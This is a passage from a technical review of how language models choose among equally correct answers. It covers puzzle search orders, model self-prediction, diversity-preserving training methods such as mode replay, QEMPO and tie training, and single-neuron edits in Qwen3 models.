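Telling the models to fill the grid house by house, in a stated order, raised the specified solution's share of answers by 27 percentage points to 39% for Qwen3-1.7B, by 38 points to 59% for OLMo, and by 54 points to 77% for gpt-oss-20b. These figures come from a second run. In the first run, a template error produced the instruction to work "from House 3" (or House 4 in larger puzzles), which could mean starting at the last house, and only Qwen3-1.7B moved clearly towards the intended solution.

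It is less clear which search describes the models' usual answers to these puzzles. Hou and Tang looked at 215 comparisons in which two models had the same default answer and a house-by-house search made the same prediction for both. The search predicted the shared default in 72% of these, against 40% for a random guess. But on 41 of the 48 puzzles, searching by house, by attribute or by fewest remaining options leads to the same solution, so the result supports some kind of ordered search without showing which one. It also covers only cases where the models agreed, which may be easier to predict.

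The order in which a request presents information can't fully explain which answer is preferred on ZebraLogic puzzles. When Hou and Tang shuffled the values, attributes and clues in each request, the default answer still made up 11 to 13 points more of the valid answers than they had forecast. Adding to the forecast a preference for each puzzle's published solution and another for alphabetical order closed less than 4% of the gap between the predicted and observed variety of answers.

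The abstract puzzles can't show whether a model starts with the entity that has the fewest options or the one the prompt mentions most. Each exclusion removes one option and names the entity once more, so both strategies give the same answers. In the rota, for example, Cara and Dan have the fewest open days, and the prompt mentions more exclusions for them than for Ana and Ben. A prompt that listed the days each nurse *can* work could separate the two explanations, since it would mention Ana and Ben more often.

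The rule also doesn't show when a model settles on its answer. To find out, Hou and Tang cut the model's written reasoning at ten-percent intervals and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. On puzzles with six solutions, at least 90% of continuations reached the original answer from about 70% of the way through for Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo, and 80% for gpt-oss-20b (medians over 12 puzzles per model). Much of the choice is therefore made while the model is writing, which limits how well anyone can predict a single reply from the prompt.

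The models' reasoning gives the rule mixed support. Models often guess an assignment, for instance by writing "Suppose E4 = V2". Their first guess matched the one constrained-first search would make in 18 of 23 OLMo responses, but in only 13 of 24 for Qwen3-1.7B and 10 of 24 for gpt-oss-20b. The models may therefore be reaching many of the correctly predicted answers without literally running a constrained-first search.

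### Can models predict their own choices?

An easier way to forecast a model's choice would be to ask the model. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested how well this works, partly on programming tasks with more than one good solution. They sampled a model's answers to a prompt and measured how often a feature appeared. They then showed the model the same prompt in a separate request and asked how likely the feature was. If the model's estimate is r and the measured rate is g, its score is

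**1 − (r − g)²**

One task asks for a function that finds how deeply parentheses are nested. A correct program can track the greatest depth with either Python's built-in max() function or an ordinary comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 0.92 probability that it would use max(), which it described as the most common choice, but it used max() in only one of five samples. Its score was about 0.48. Five samples give only a rough rate, but a model that used max() 92% of the time would use it at most once in five samples in only about one of every 5,000 sets.

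The same model also failed to predict how a small change to the prompt would affect its code. Asked for a function that returns the largest item in a list, it wrote a loop in two of five samples and called max() in the other three. Zeng and colleagues then added an instruction to introduce helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_". The model had predicted that it would probably still use max(), but all five new samples used a loop.

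Raw scores can make such forecasts look better than they are. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores at least 0.75, because the error is never larger than 0.5. In a check with six frontier models, the average score for predicting features was 0.767. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall tendencies, such as its average rate across all the prompts. The difference, which they call skill, is 0 for a model that only matches this predictor.

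The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 over nine kinds of question. Only some of these questions concern a choice between correct answers. Others concern whether the model will answer correctly, or which part of a prompt affects its answer most, so the average does not measure how well models predict their output policy.

Training improved the average predictive skill of three open models, but this doesn't mean that they gained special knowledge of themselves. Zeng and colleagues found that a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama could, though another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on records of both models' behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well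 as the other predicted its own.

Without such training, a model's account of itself may be mostly a guess about AI systems in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as whether they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. When the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The average measured behaviour of other models was a better predictor than the model's own account, with a correlation of 0.53.

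Those evaluations mostly concern good and bad behaviour, where a model may be biased towards describing itself favourably. An earlier experiment by Laine and colleagues, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), is closer to a choice between equally correct answers. They asked models which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. Every model tested did only slightly better than chance, but these models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

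Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, obtained a more favourable result with ethical dilemmas that have no verifiable answer. They had a model reason about each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two possible actions. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to those choices than its answers were when it was asked to resolve the dilemma immediately.

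Across this and three other tasks, models also predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The other tasks include predicting a particular word of a reply and recognising which version of a question produced an answer, so this average doesn't show that models are better at predicting their own choices between valid options. Even if they are, the advantage might not come from access to their own decision process. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined several apparent cases of introspection and found that a simple linear classifier could match the model's performance using only a numerical representation of the input text.

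## Can the choice be changed without making the model less correct?

An intervention that changes only output policy must change q, the shares of the correct answers, while keeping P, the chance of a correct answer, within a margin fixed beforehand. Hou and Tang set this margin at 3 percentage points for the abstract puzzles and 5 for ZebraLogic.

A change in q may widen it, spreading answers over more of the valid solutions, or redirect it towards one chosen solution. A model may be good at only one of these. For example, it can follow every stated preference and still give the same rota to everyone who states none.

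### Changing the prompt or the temperature

Hou and Tang compared five ways to widen the answers:

- *Randomised presentation*: a program relabels the values and shuffles the facts before each request, then translates the answer back.
- *Random search order*: a program draws an order for the entities and their values, and the prompt tells the model to follow it and keep the first choice that leads to a complete solution.
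- *Random-choice instruction*: the prompt asks the model to choose one of the solutions uniformly at random.
- *Higher temperature*: the sampling temperature rises by 0.25.
- *Enumerate, then choose*: the model lists every solution and then picks one at random.

The table shows results for the abstract puzzles with six solutions. The first figure in each cell is breadth (the effective number of solutions as a percentage of all valid solutions), and the second is validity.

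| | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 41 / 98 | 34 / 91 | 45 / 100 |
| Randomised presentation | 77 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 81 / 100 |
| Random search order | 73 / 98 | 85 / 96 | 84 / 99 |
| Random-choice instruction | 37 / 99 | 35 / 91 | 46 / 100 |
| Higher temperature | 41 / 99 | 41 / 90 | 54 / 100 |
| Enumerate, then choose | 34 / 100 | 66 / 67 | 70 / 97 |

Across all 72 abstract puzzles, randomised presentation raised breadth by 28 to 39 points and passed the validity test in all four models, including gpt-oss-120b. A random search order raised breadth by 26 to 42 points in the three models that received it. It failed the validity test only for OLMo, whose validity rose by more than the test allowed. Instructing the models to choose at random changed breadth by no more than 2 points.

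The rota from the previous section illustrates the difference. Suppose a model always places the nurses with the fewest open days first and gives each the earliest day in the list that works. With the days listed from Monday to Thursday, it returns rota 4 every time. If a program shuffles the list before each request, Cara is equally likely to get Wednesday or Thursday, and Dan is equally likely to get Monday or Tuesday. Those two assignments determine the rest, so each of the four rotas appears a quarter of the time, although the model's procedure hasn't changed. Asking the model to choose at random doesn't reorder the list, so a model that reports the first rota it finds will still report rota 4.

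Shuffling doesn't always produce an even spread. If the model placed the nurses in name order instead, Ana would get Monday, Wednesday or Thursday with equal probability. Monday leads to rota 1 or 2, Wednesday only to rota 3, and Thursday only to rota 4, so rotas 3 and 4 would each appear a third of the time, and rotas 1 and 2 a sixth of the time each.

Hou and Tang used their search procedures to forecast the effect of randomised presentation before testing it. For the six-solution puzzles, they predicted gains of 34, 45 and 32 points, and the observed gains were 36, 45 and 36. The forecasts overestimated breadth both before and after the change, but the close match in the gains supports the explanation. However, they tried only one wording of the random-choice instruction, and they cite other work that recovered some variety by asking a model to write several responses with a probability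 for each.

Temperature is less selective because it flattens the probabilities at every token, even where only one continuation is correct. Raising it by 0.25 added 2 to 9 points of breadth on the abstract puzzles. Raising it by 0.5 cut validity by 87 points for OLMo and 91 for gpt-oss-20b, though Hou and Tang did not complete this test for every puzzle. Qwen3-1.7B was unaffected, perhaps because it started from a lower temperature and its settings exclude unlikely tokens from sampling.

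Across all the abstract puzzles, enumerating the solutions first widened the range of answers by 20 points for OLMo and 23 for gpt-oss-20b, but narrowed it by 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. It also lowered OLMo's validity by 20 points.

The gains were smaller on ZebraLogic. Randomised presentation raised breadth by 13 to 26 points, but it failed the validity test for Qwen3-1.7B, whose validity fell by 4.0 points, and the interval extended to a loss of 7.7. A random search order raised breadth by 11 to 24 points. It also failed for Qwen3-1.7B, because the interval extended to a gain of 5.1 points, just over the limit. Only the first failure would worry a user, since the second came from a possible gain in validity. The higher temperature added at most 9 points of breadth, and validity fell by 8.7 points for OLMo and 6.7 for gpt-oss-20b.

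Randomised presentation also takes less compute. It made the ZebraLogic outputs 2% to 6% longer, while specifying a search order made them 14% to 72% longer.

Specifying an order can determine which solution the model gives, as well as widen the range of solutions, because each order leads to one solution. But to get a particular rota this way, someone has to know which order leads to it, and finding that out usually means solving the problem first.

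In both successful methods, a program supplies the randomness and the model only has to solve the problem it receives. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose among tools that do the same job, applies a similar idea to AI agents. It filters the available tools down to those relevant to the request, then picks one uniformly at random. This removes the model's preference among the remaining tools, but correctness now depends on the filter. If four tools pass and one of them can't do the job, the agent will choose that tool a quarter of the time, while a model with a strong preference for one of the working tools would always choose correctly.

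### Asking for a particular style or method

Proofs are harder to steer than puzzle answers. Petrov and colleagues found that prompts could change how concise a proof was, how much calculation it used and how easy it was to follow, but correctness often dropped moderately. Each model also largely kept its own style.

There are at least two plausible reasons for the drop in correctness. First, one style of proof may be harder to write than another, whereas the solutions to an abstract puzzle are all much alike. For example, a prompt that discourages calculation may rule out the only method the model can carry out reliably. Second, the correctness check requires every step to follow from the previous ones, so a model that tries to be brief may leave out a step and fail.

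Petrov and colleagues also tested whether models could use a specified technique. They collected human solutions to each problem, grouped them by technique, and asked models to solve the problem with each technique. An attempt succeeded only if the proof was correct and used the technique substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol did best.

This measure is useful for a student who needs a proof by induction, but it combines quality and policy. A success rate of 45% could come from a model that always uses the requested technique and is correct 45% of the time, or from one that is always correct but uses the technique in only 45% of its proofs. More training in the technique might help the first model, while the second model often doesn't follow the request.

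### Practising every solution equally often

The methods so far leave the model's weights alone. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead changed RLVR, which tends to strengthen whichever correct answer is already most common. Their method, mode replay, repeats the following steps during training:

1. The model gives 16 answers to a problem. The verifier rejects the wrong ones and labels each correct one with its solution mode.
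2. The program calculates the usual RLVR update from these answers.
3. If the model has found a new mode for this problem, the program stores one example of it. Further copies change nothing. The store holds up to 16 modes per problem.
4. The program takes the next problem in rotation that has stored examples, and adds an update that raises the probability of all of them, with equal weight.

The researchers call the method Re:Dr when they add it to Dr.GRPO and Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL, a form of RLVR that gives correct answers more weight when they are rare.

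The simplified model from the section on training shows why equal practice helps. There, RLVR raises the score of a correct answer at the rate p(1 − P), which approaches zero as the answer becomes rare. If k answers are in the store and replay has weight w, replay adds w(1/k − p) to the rate for each of them. For an answer that has almost disappeared, this is still about w/k. If two stored answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, their log-odds now change as follows:

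**d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂) × (1 − P − w)**

Without replay, w is 0 and the equation reduces to the earlier one. With replay, the leading answer's advantage starts to shrink once the error rate falls below w, so if w is 0.1, it starts to shrink when accuracy passes 90%.

The real method is less exact. It stores one of many possible wordings for each solution, and the update averages over the tokens of that text so that long examples don't count for more. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore note that training equally on each solution doesn't guarantee equal probabilities.

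The control for each method ran the same program with the replay update set to zero. The table gives the gains after training, averaged over the ModeBench tasks. Pass@8 is the share of problems solved at least once in eight replies.

| Model | Re:Max over MaxRL, pass@8 | Re:Max over MaxRL, PCMD | Re:Dr over Dr.GRPO, pass@8 | Re:Dr over Dr.GRPO, PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +31 points | +0.30 | +34 points | +0.29 |
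| Falcon3-1B | +13 points | +0.05 | +44 points | +0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +15 points | +0.09 | +28 points | +0.13 |

The control uses the same number of new answers and updates as replay, but less total computation, because replay also processes the stored examples. The extra computation alone seems unlikely to explain the variety, since longer training and larger groups of answers barely changed PCMD in the smallest model.

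Accuracy probably improved because replay still provides a training signal when the 16 answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, and the ordinary update provides none.

Replay clearly avoids a loss of accuracy, but it changes quality and policy together. d'Aliberti and colleagues came closer to changing policy alone by keeping replay and varying only how much weight each solution got in practice. They compared equal weights with weights proportional to how often the model found each solution. In the smallest model, equal weights added 0.32 correct solutions beyond the first in eight replies. The estimated change in pass@8 was 1 point, with an interval from −12 to +14. There is no sign of a loss, but the interval would be far too wide to meet Hou and Tang's 3-point standard for showing that there isn't one.

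The balance between accuracy and variety also depended on the task. In single runs with Qwen2.5-7B, Re:Max solved 82% of graph-colouring problems at least once in eight replies (pass@8), compared with 40% for MaxRL, and its PCMD was 0.35, compared with 0.06. On MathIR, MaxRL ended up solving nothing, while Re:Max solved 74% of problems but almost always by the same route (PCMD 0.02). On PantryPlan, Re:Max's pass@8 was only 2 points higher than MaxRL's, and its PCMD was slightly lower.

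Some of the added variety was useful. The researchers took eight answers from each trained model, removed an option, such as an ingredient or a colour, from the task, and checked the same answers again. The eight answers from a model trained with replay were more likely to include one that still worked.

Replay can store only solutions that the model finds, and it needs a verifier that can tell them apart. A verifier that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem cannot distinguish between derivations of it. Replay still raised the average accuracy of single replies on MATH-500 from 47.0% with Dr.GRPO to 53.7%, but this test doesn't measure the variety of derivations.

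### Rewarding variety directly

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, use a method that needs no store of solutions. Their method, QEMPO, maximises the entropy of the model's output while requiring the average reward to stay at least as high as standard training would achieve. The optimal model is

**π\*(y) = exp(λ r(y)) / Z**

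Here r(y) and Z mean the same as in the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, and λ depends on how strict the quality requirement is. Unlike that formula, this one leaves out the reference model's probability for y. So if the reference model split two equally rewarded answers 60/40, the optimal QEMPO model would split them 50/50.

A variant called QEMPO-KL also limits the distance from the reference model. Its formula raises the reference probability to a power between 0 and 1, which multiplies the log-odds between equally rewarded answers by that power. With the experiments' main settings, the power is about 0.71, so a 60/40 split becomes 57/43 and a ratio of 97 to 1 becomes about 26 to 1.

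As with the KL penalty, a small difference in reward can have a large effect. Pan and colleagues mainly used a λ of 250, at which a reward difference of 0.01 makes one answer about 12 times as likely as the other. In the theory, λ takes whatever value satisfies the quality requirement, but in the experiments they set it by hand, so the experimental results are needed to tell whether quality was maintained.

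When Pan and colleagues first trained a model on mathematics problems, they encouraged entropy in all its answers, and entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply. They attribute this to problems on which the model earned no reward, where it could still improve its objective by making its wrong answers more varied. Training became much more stable when they encouraged entropy only where the answers were correct.

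They also trained four models on a standard preference dataset and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. In the table, the first figure is diversity, averaged over measures of vocabulary, meaning and grammar, and the second is a quality score from GPT-4o.

| Starting model | Standard preference tuning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
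| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 / 7.90 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 / 7.80 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

QEMPO increased diversity in every model without lowering the quality score. QEMPO-KL lowered the quality score by about half a point for Llama-3.1-8B. Pan and colleagues also tested Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues designed to reduce the narrowing caused by preference tuning. It gave the most diverse answers for Qwen2.5-7B, with a diversity score of 40.8, but for Llama-3.1-8B it produced lower diversity and quality than standard tuning.

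These scores are weaker evidence about output policy than PCMD because they cover every response, good or bad, and part of the diversity score measures wording.

On mathematics problems, models trained with QEMPO solved about as many in one attempt as models given standard training, and more when allowed many attempts. This doesn't show that their correct solutions became more varied, because success in repeated attempts at a problem depends on P and not on q.

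QEMPO is easier than replay to apply to open-ended writing, because it doesn't require defining when two answers are the same solution. But when QEMPO trains on the model's own samples, it can't reinforce a correct answer that the model has stopped producing. Replay can reinforce such an answer if it is already in the store.

### Training on ties

In preference tuning, a model can also learn to favour a feature that doesn't matter. If the better response in most training pairs is the longer one, the model may learn to prefer longer responses. Moya and colleagues (2026) prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, preference tuning gives weight to such features even with unlimited data and perfectly accurate labels.

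Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses to the data. The label that says which response is better is either random or appears once in each direction. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), calculates a margin m for each pair, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the first response. If a pair appears with both labels, its total loss is

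**−ln σ(m) − ln σ(−m)**

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formulas for ability. The loss is 1.39 when m is 0 and 2.25 when m is 2 or −2, so training pushes the margin towards zero. Both responses are equally good, so any margin between them must come from features that don't affect quality. Training therefore reduces the weight on those features, even if nobody has identified them.

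Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also contained irrelevant details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, that were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed.

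| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The last two rows use the same amount of data, so the extra examples alone can't explain why the more contrasting ties did better on the reversed test. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs increased from 2,000 to 128,000. It reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

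In this case, correcting a preference between equally good options improved accuracy when one option was better. But the experiment used one small model and artificial data, and it measured only accuracy, not whether the model chose evenly between two equally good hotels.

The DPO formula gives a reason to doubt that it would. For two responses A and B, the margin is

**m = β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)]**

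This is zero when the trained model has the same ratio between A and B as the reference model. Balanced labels therefore discourage a new preference between two tied responses, but they don't remove one the model already had. QEMPO's version of this loss leaves out the reference model, so the same labels would push the two probabilities towards equality.

Finding suitable ties takes work. A developer can let annotators mark two responses as equally good, or have a model rewrite a response without changing its quality and then check the result. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Moya and colleagues, uses a limited training budget on the ties expected to most reduce reliance on irrelevant features.

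The ties don't need to be exact, and the hotel experiment used near-ties. A consistent error in judging them is more serious. If a judge gives too much credit for a confident tone and rates a confident response and a cautious one as equal, the confident one will usually be worse in substance. Training on the pair as a tie then teaches the model the judge's mistake, that confidence can make up for weaker substance.

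## What does it show when an edit inside the model changes its choice?

Researchers can also change a model's choice by changing a number the model computes while answering, without altering the prompt or the weights. Huang and Liu did this to single neurons in three related Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B rarely answered 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 40, but it usually did after they switched off one neuron.

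This shows that the neuron can control the choice, but not that it normally determines it. Huang and Liu's later tests suggest that the neuron accounts for little of how the model's choices vary with its instructions.

### What a neuron does

Qwen3-4B processes each token in 36 layers, which Huang and Liu number from 0 to 35. The layers work on a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts with numbers that represent the token, and each layer adds its output to the running sum (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). After the last layer, the model converts the total into next-token probabilities.

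Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, using separate units called heads. The MLP works only on the current token, and in Qwen3-4B it has 9,728 neurons per layer. Each neuron has an activation z, which changes with the text, and a fixed list of weights v, and it adds z × v to the residual stream. Setting z to zero removes the neuron's contribution, while adding a fixed amount c to z adds c × v to the residual stream.

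### Choosing which neuron to edit

Qwen3-4B has about 350,000 neurons, so Huang and Liu first picked candidates using two scores that take little compute. They ran the model on twelve prompts that asked for a number from 1 to 30, then changed the top of the range to 20, 35, 40 or 50 and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed.

The first score comes from a method called perturbation probing. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, calculate it from one run on the original prompt and one on a changed prompt:

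**score = c × Δa**

Here Δa is the change in the neuron's activation, and c is how strongly its weights push directly towards one set of next tokens over another. The score is low if the activation stays the same or if the neuron pushes about equally towards both sets. The second score, gradient attribution, replaces c with the rate at which the log-odds between two answers change with the activation. Unlike c, this rate includes the neuron's effects through later layers.

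A high score does not prove that a neuron matters. For six of the eight behaviours that Liu and colleagues tested in Qwen3-4B, including recalling facts and choosing between English and Chinese, removing the fifty highest-scoring neurons had no effect. Gradient scores can also miss neurons that matter. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) describes a neuron that can make Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add, although its gradient score was the lowest in a pool of 61.

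Huang and Liu therefore switched off each of their twenty best candidates. They kept the neurons whose removal left the model's favourite number unchanged for the ranges 1–10, 1–30 and 1–100, then chose the one whose removal most increased the share of 17 for the range 1–40. This was neuron 8172 in layer 29. It ranked first by gradient but only 31st by perturbation probing, so they would have missed it if they had used the probing score alone. The search covered only the last quarter of the layers, and Huang and Liu had already noticed this neuron in exploratory tests.

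### Testing the edit on new prompts

A neuron chosen for its effect on a few prompts may have no effect on others, so Huang and Liu wrote twenty new requests for a number from 1 to 40. For each request that met their rules about answer format, they sampled 32 replies with and without the neuron.

| Model | Wordings used | Replies of 17, normally | Replies of 17, neuron switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
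| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 2% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 15% | 95% |

The neuron is in the same position in the first two models and in a different one in Qwen3-8B. As a control, Huang and Liu switched off 100 random neurons with similarly large weights in each model. None raised the share of 17 by more than 0.3 percentage points. But the control neurons were matched on weights (v), not activation (z), and switching off a neuron whose activation is already near zero removes little.

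The effect of switching off neuron 8172 depends on the range in the prompt, so it would be wrong to call it an "anti-17 neuron". In a set of twelve prompts, switching it off raised the log-odds of 17 over 15 every time when the range was 1–40, by a median of 1.46 nats, and lowered them every time when the range was 1–30, by a median of 1.47. Huang and Liu suggest that at 1–40 the neuron supports numbers beginning with 2 or 3, so switching it off makes numbers beginning with 1 more likely, and the rest of the model favours 17 among those.

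The neuron also affects some questions with only one right answer. Huang and Liu gave Qwen3-4B 571 short arithmetic and counting problems. Switching the neuron off changed the probability of the correct answer by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points on 3.4% of the problems and by 62 points on one. Many of the sensitive problems were equations for which two answers were almost equally likely, and control neurons had similar effects on those equations. Even so, a developer could not assume that this edit changes only output policy.

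### Edits of a fixed size

Switching a neuron off changes the residual stream by an amount that depends on how active the neuron was. Huang and Liu therefore also tested edits of a fixed size, on eighteen prompts that asked for a number from 1 to 30. They edited neuron 8172 and, separately, a neuron in layer 34. Beforehand, they recorded their predictions that increasing the first neuron's activation would favour 17 over 23, increasing the second's would favour 23 over 17, and decreasing either would have the opposite effect.

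Huang and Liu edited each of two neurons in two directions on eighteen prompts, making 72 edits in total. Seventy edits moved the log-odds between 17 and 23 in the predicted direction by more than 0.05 nat, the smallest change they counted. The other two had effects too small to count.

Each target neuron had one control neuron, whose edit was scaled to add a contribution of the same size. In layer 29, 20 of the 36 control edits also moved the log-odds in the direction predicted for the target, so the direction alone is weak evidence. The size of the effect is better evidence, since editing neuron 8172 moved the log-odds by about 0.6 nat on average and editing its control moved them by about 0.06. The effect of the control in layer 34 never exceeded the 0.05 threshold.

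The 72 results are also far from independent, because the prompts resemble one another and each contributes four results. Huang and Liu had used twelve of the prompts to choose the neurons. On the other six, 22 of 24 edits had the predicted effect.

These edits came closer to changing only the output policy. Increasing the activation of neuron 8172 changed the total probability of the thirty valid numbers, written as digits, by less than 0.001 percentage points on seventeen of the eighteen prompts. On the other prompt, the total fell from 84% to 75%, though some of the lost probability may have gone to valid replies in another form.

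### Predicting the distribution and predicting the winner

One of the 70 successful predictions concerns an edit that turned the model away from 17. The edit increased the activation of neuron 8172 on the prompt mentioned earlier, where 17 leads 15 only narrowly:

| Number | Share without the edit | Share with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 59.6% | 49.2% |
| 15 | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| 23 | 0.00002% | 0.00001% |

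The log-odds of 17 over 23 rose by 0.40 nat, as predicted, because the tiny probability of 23 fell by almost half while that of 17 fell by about a sixth. But 15 gained enough probability to become the most likely answer. A correct prediction about two numbers may therefore not show which of the thirty will be the most likely answer.

Huang and Liu next tried to predict the whole distribution. For each prompt, they calculated the median change that the edit made to each number's log-probability across the other seventeen prompts. They applied these medians to the prompt's unedited distribution and rescaled the result to add up to 1. They measured the error as the KL divergence between the real distribution and the predicted one. Over the eighteen prompts, the error was 89% smaller than the error from assuming that the edit did nothing.

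The prediction still missed the only case in which the most likely answer changed. On that prompt, the estimate gave 17 a probability of about 52.7% and 15 about 47.3%. Although the estimate removed 89% of the KL error on this prompt too, it was off by 3.5 percentage points, which was enough to put 17 ahead when 15 was actually more likely.

A prediction can also name the right winner but miss the change in probability. Someone who assumes that the edit does nothing will miss all of that change, yet still name the right winner on seventeen of the eighteen prompts, as many as the estimate does. Which prediction is more useful depends on how people use the model. With greedy decoding, a user sees the answer switch completely from 17 to 15. With sampling at a temperature of 1, the answer 17 drops from about six replies in ten to about five in ten, and PCMD barely rises, from 0.48 to 0.50.

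Huang and Liu calculated the 89% figure after seeing the results. Two prompts account for 86% of the total movement, so the pooled figure mostly reflects those two.

The calculation does show that the edit affects more than the first digit. A prediction that was exactly right about how probability moved between first digits, but ignored movement among numbers with the same first digit, could have removed only 41% of the error. Much of the rest came from the prompt on which 15 overtook 17, both of which start with 1.

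### Why a similar push switches one answer but not another

Whether an edit changes the winner depends on how far ahead the winner was. After the model has written the digit 1, the choice between 17 and 15 comes down to the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the next digit. Huang and Liu measured these log-odds on the prompt where the answer switched and on two other wordings:

| Prompt | Before the edit | Change | After the edit | Reply |
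|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the answer switched | 0.390 | −0.420 | −0.030 | 17 becomes 15 |
| First new wording | 10.931 | −0.360 | 10.571 | 17 both times |
| Second new wording | 5.853 | −0.416 | 5.437 | 17 both times |

The edit pushed towards 5 by a similar amount each time (5% more on the first new wording). On the prompt where the answer switched, 7 was only about 1.5 times as likely as 5 before the edit, so the push made 5 more likely. On the first new wording, 7 fell from about 56,000 times as likely as 5 to about 39,000 times, a change no user would notice.

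Such near ties were uncommon. Across the eighteen prompts in the fixed-size test, the median gap between 17 and 15 was 19.8 nats, and the second-smallest was 3.0. Huang and Liu found the switch by looking through all 199 conditions they had measured, and an edit changed the most likely number in only that one. The case shows that a small push can change the default, but not how often this happens.

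The switch in the greedy reply also makes the edit's effect look more abrupt than it is. When Huang and Liu varied the edit's size, the underlying probabilities changed gradually, but the greedy reply was still 17 at 87.5% of full strength and was 15 at 100%.

### How an edit before the first digit changes the second

In the case where the answer switched, the edited and unedited runs both wrote 1 as the first digit. The sequence was:

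1. Just before the answer, the edit raised the neuron's activation from about −9.9 to −8.0.
2. Both runs produced the digit 1, and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed it.
3. The model processed the 1 and chose the next digit, which was 7 in the unedited run and 5 in the edited one.

At the third step, the two runs had identical text and no active edit, so something stored earlier must have caused the difference. As a language model processes a token, the attention part of every layer normally saves numbers for that position in a cache, and the model can use them when it processes later tokens. The edit took effect after layer 29's attention, so it could change only what layers 30 to 35 saved.

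Huang and Liu confirmed this by swapping saved numbers between the two runs. Swapping everything the edit had affected also swapped the answers, as expected. Swapping only layers 32 and 33 had about 68% of that effect, which restored 17 in the edited run but did not produce 15 in the unedited one. This partial swap moved both runs by the same amount, but the edited run was only 0.03 nat from the tie, while the unedited run was 0.39 nat away.

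The same narrow gap makes it risky to judge a component's importance by whether restoring its output restores the answer. Attention head 26 in layer 33 reads some of the altered numbers from the cache. Huang and Liu replaced this head's output with what it would have produced if the relevant saved numbers had come from the unedited run, and the answer returned to 17. The answer also returned to 17 when they did the same with the other 31 heads in the layer and left head 26 alone. However, head 26 moved the log-odds by 0.153 nat and the other heads together moved them by 0.034, a difference that the answers alone don't show.

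This difference arose in the MLPs of the last two layers, 34 and 35, rather than directly from the heads. The two interventions had almost the same direct effect on the choice between 7 and 5, at 0.022 and 0.023 nat. When Huang and Liu held the output of those MLPs fixed, the difference between the two effects fell from 0.119 nat to 0.0025 nat. On the first new wording, holding them fixed left the other heads with a slightly larger effect than head 26.

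How much a component affects the answer depends on what later layers do with its output, which can vary from prompt to prompt. This is one reason a neuron's weights alone are a poor predictor of the effect of editing it.

### Does the neuron explain the model's usual choices?

Editing a neuron's activation shows what the model would choose if that activation were different. To explain the unedited model's choices, researchers also need to know whether the activation differs between prompts that lead to different answers, and whether that difference affects which answer the model gives.

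Huang and Liu tested this by copying the neuron's natural activation from one prompt to another. One prompt in each pair was an ordinary request for a number, and the other asked the model to give every number an equal chance. If the neuron carried the effect of the instruction, copying its value should have moved the first prompt's distribution towards the second's. They measured this as progress:

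**progress = 1 − remaining distance / original distance**

A score of 1 means the distributions now match, 0 means no movement, and a negative score means movement away. The average scores in the three models were 0.009, 0.017 and 0.001. Changing the instruction itself moved roughly two thirds of the probability to different numbers.

Some swaps had larger effects than the average suggests. Between 7% and 13% moved more than a tenth of the probability, sometimes away from the other prompt's distribution. The progress score can also understate movement when two distributions are far apart. In an example Huang and Liu calculate, moving half the distance in log-odds gives a score of only 0.065. But the median swap moved less than 2% of the probability, so the formula alone doesn't explain the low scores.

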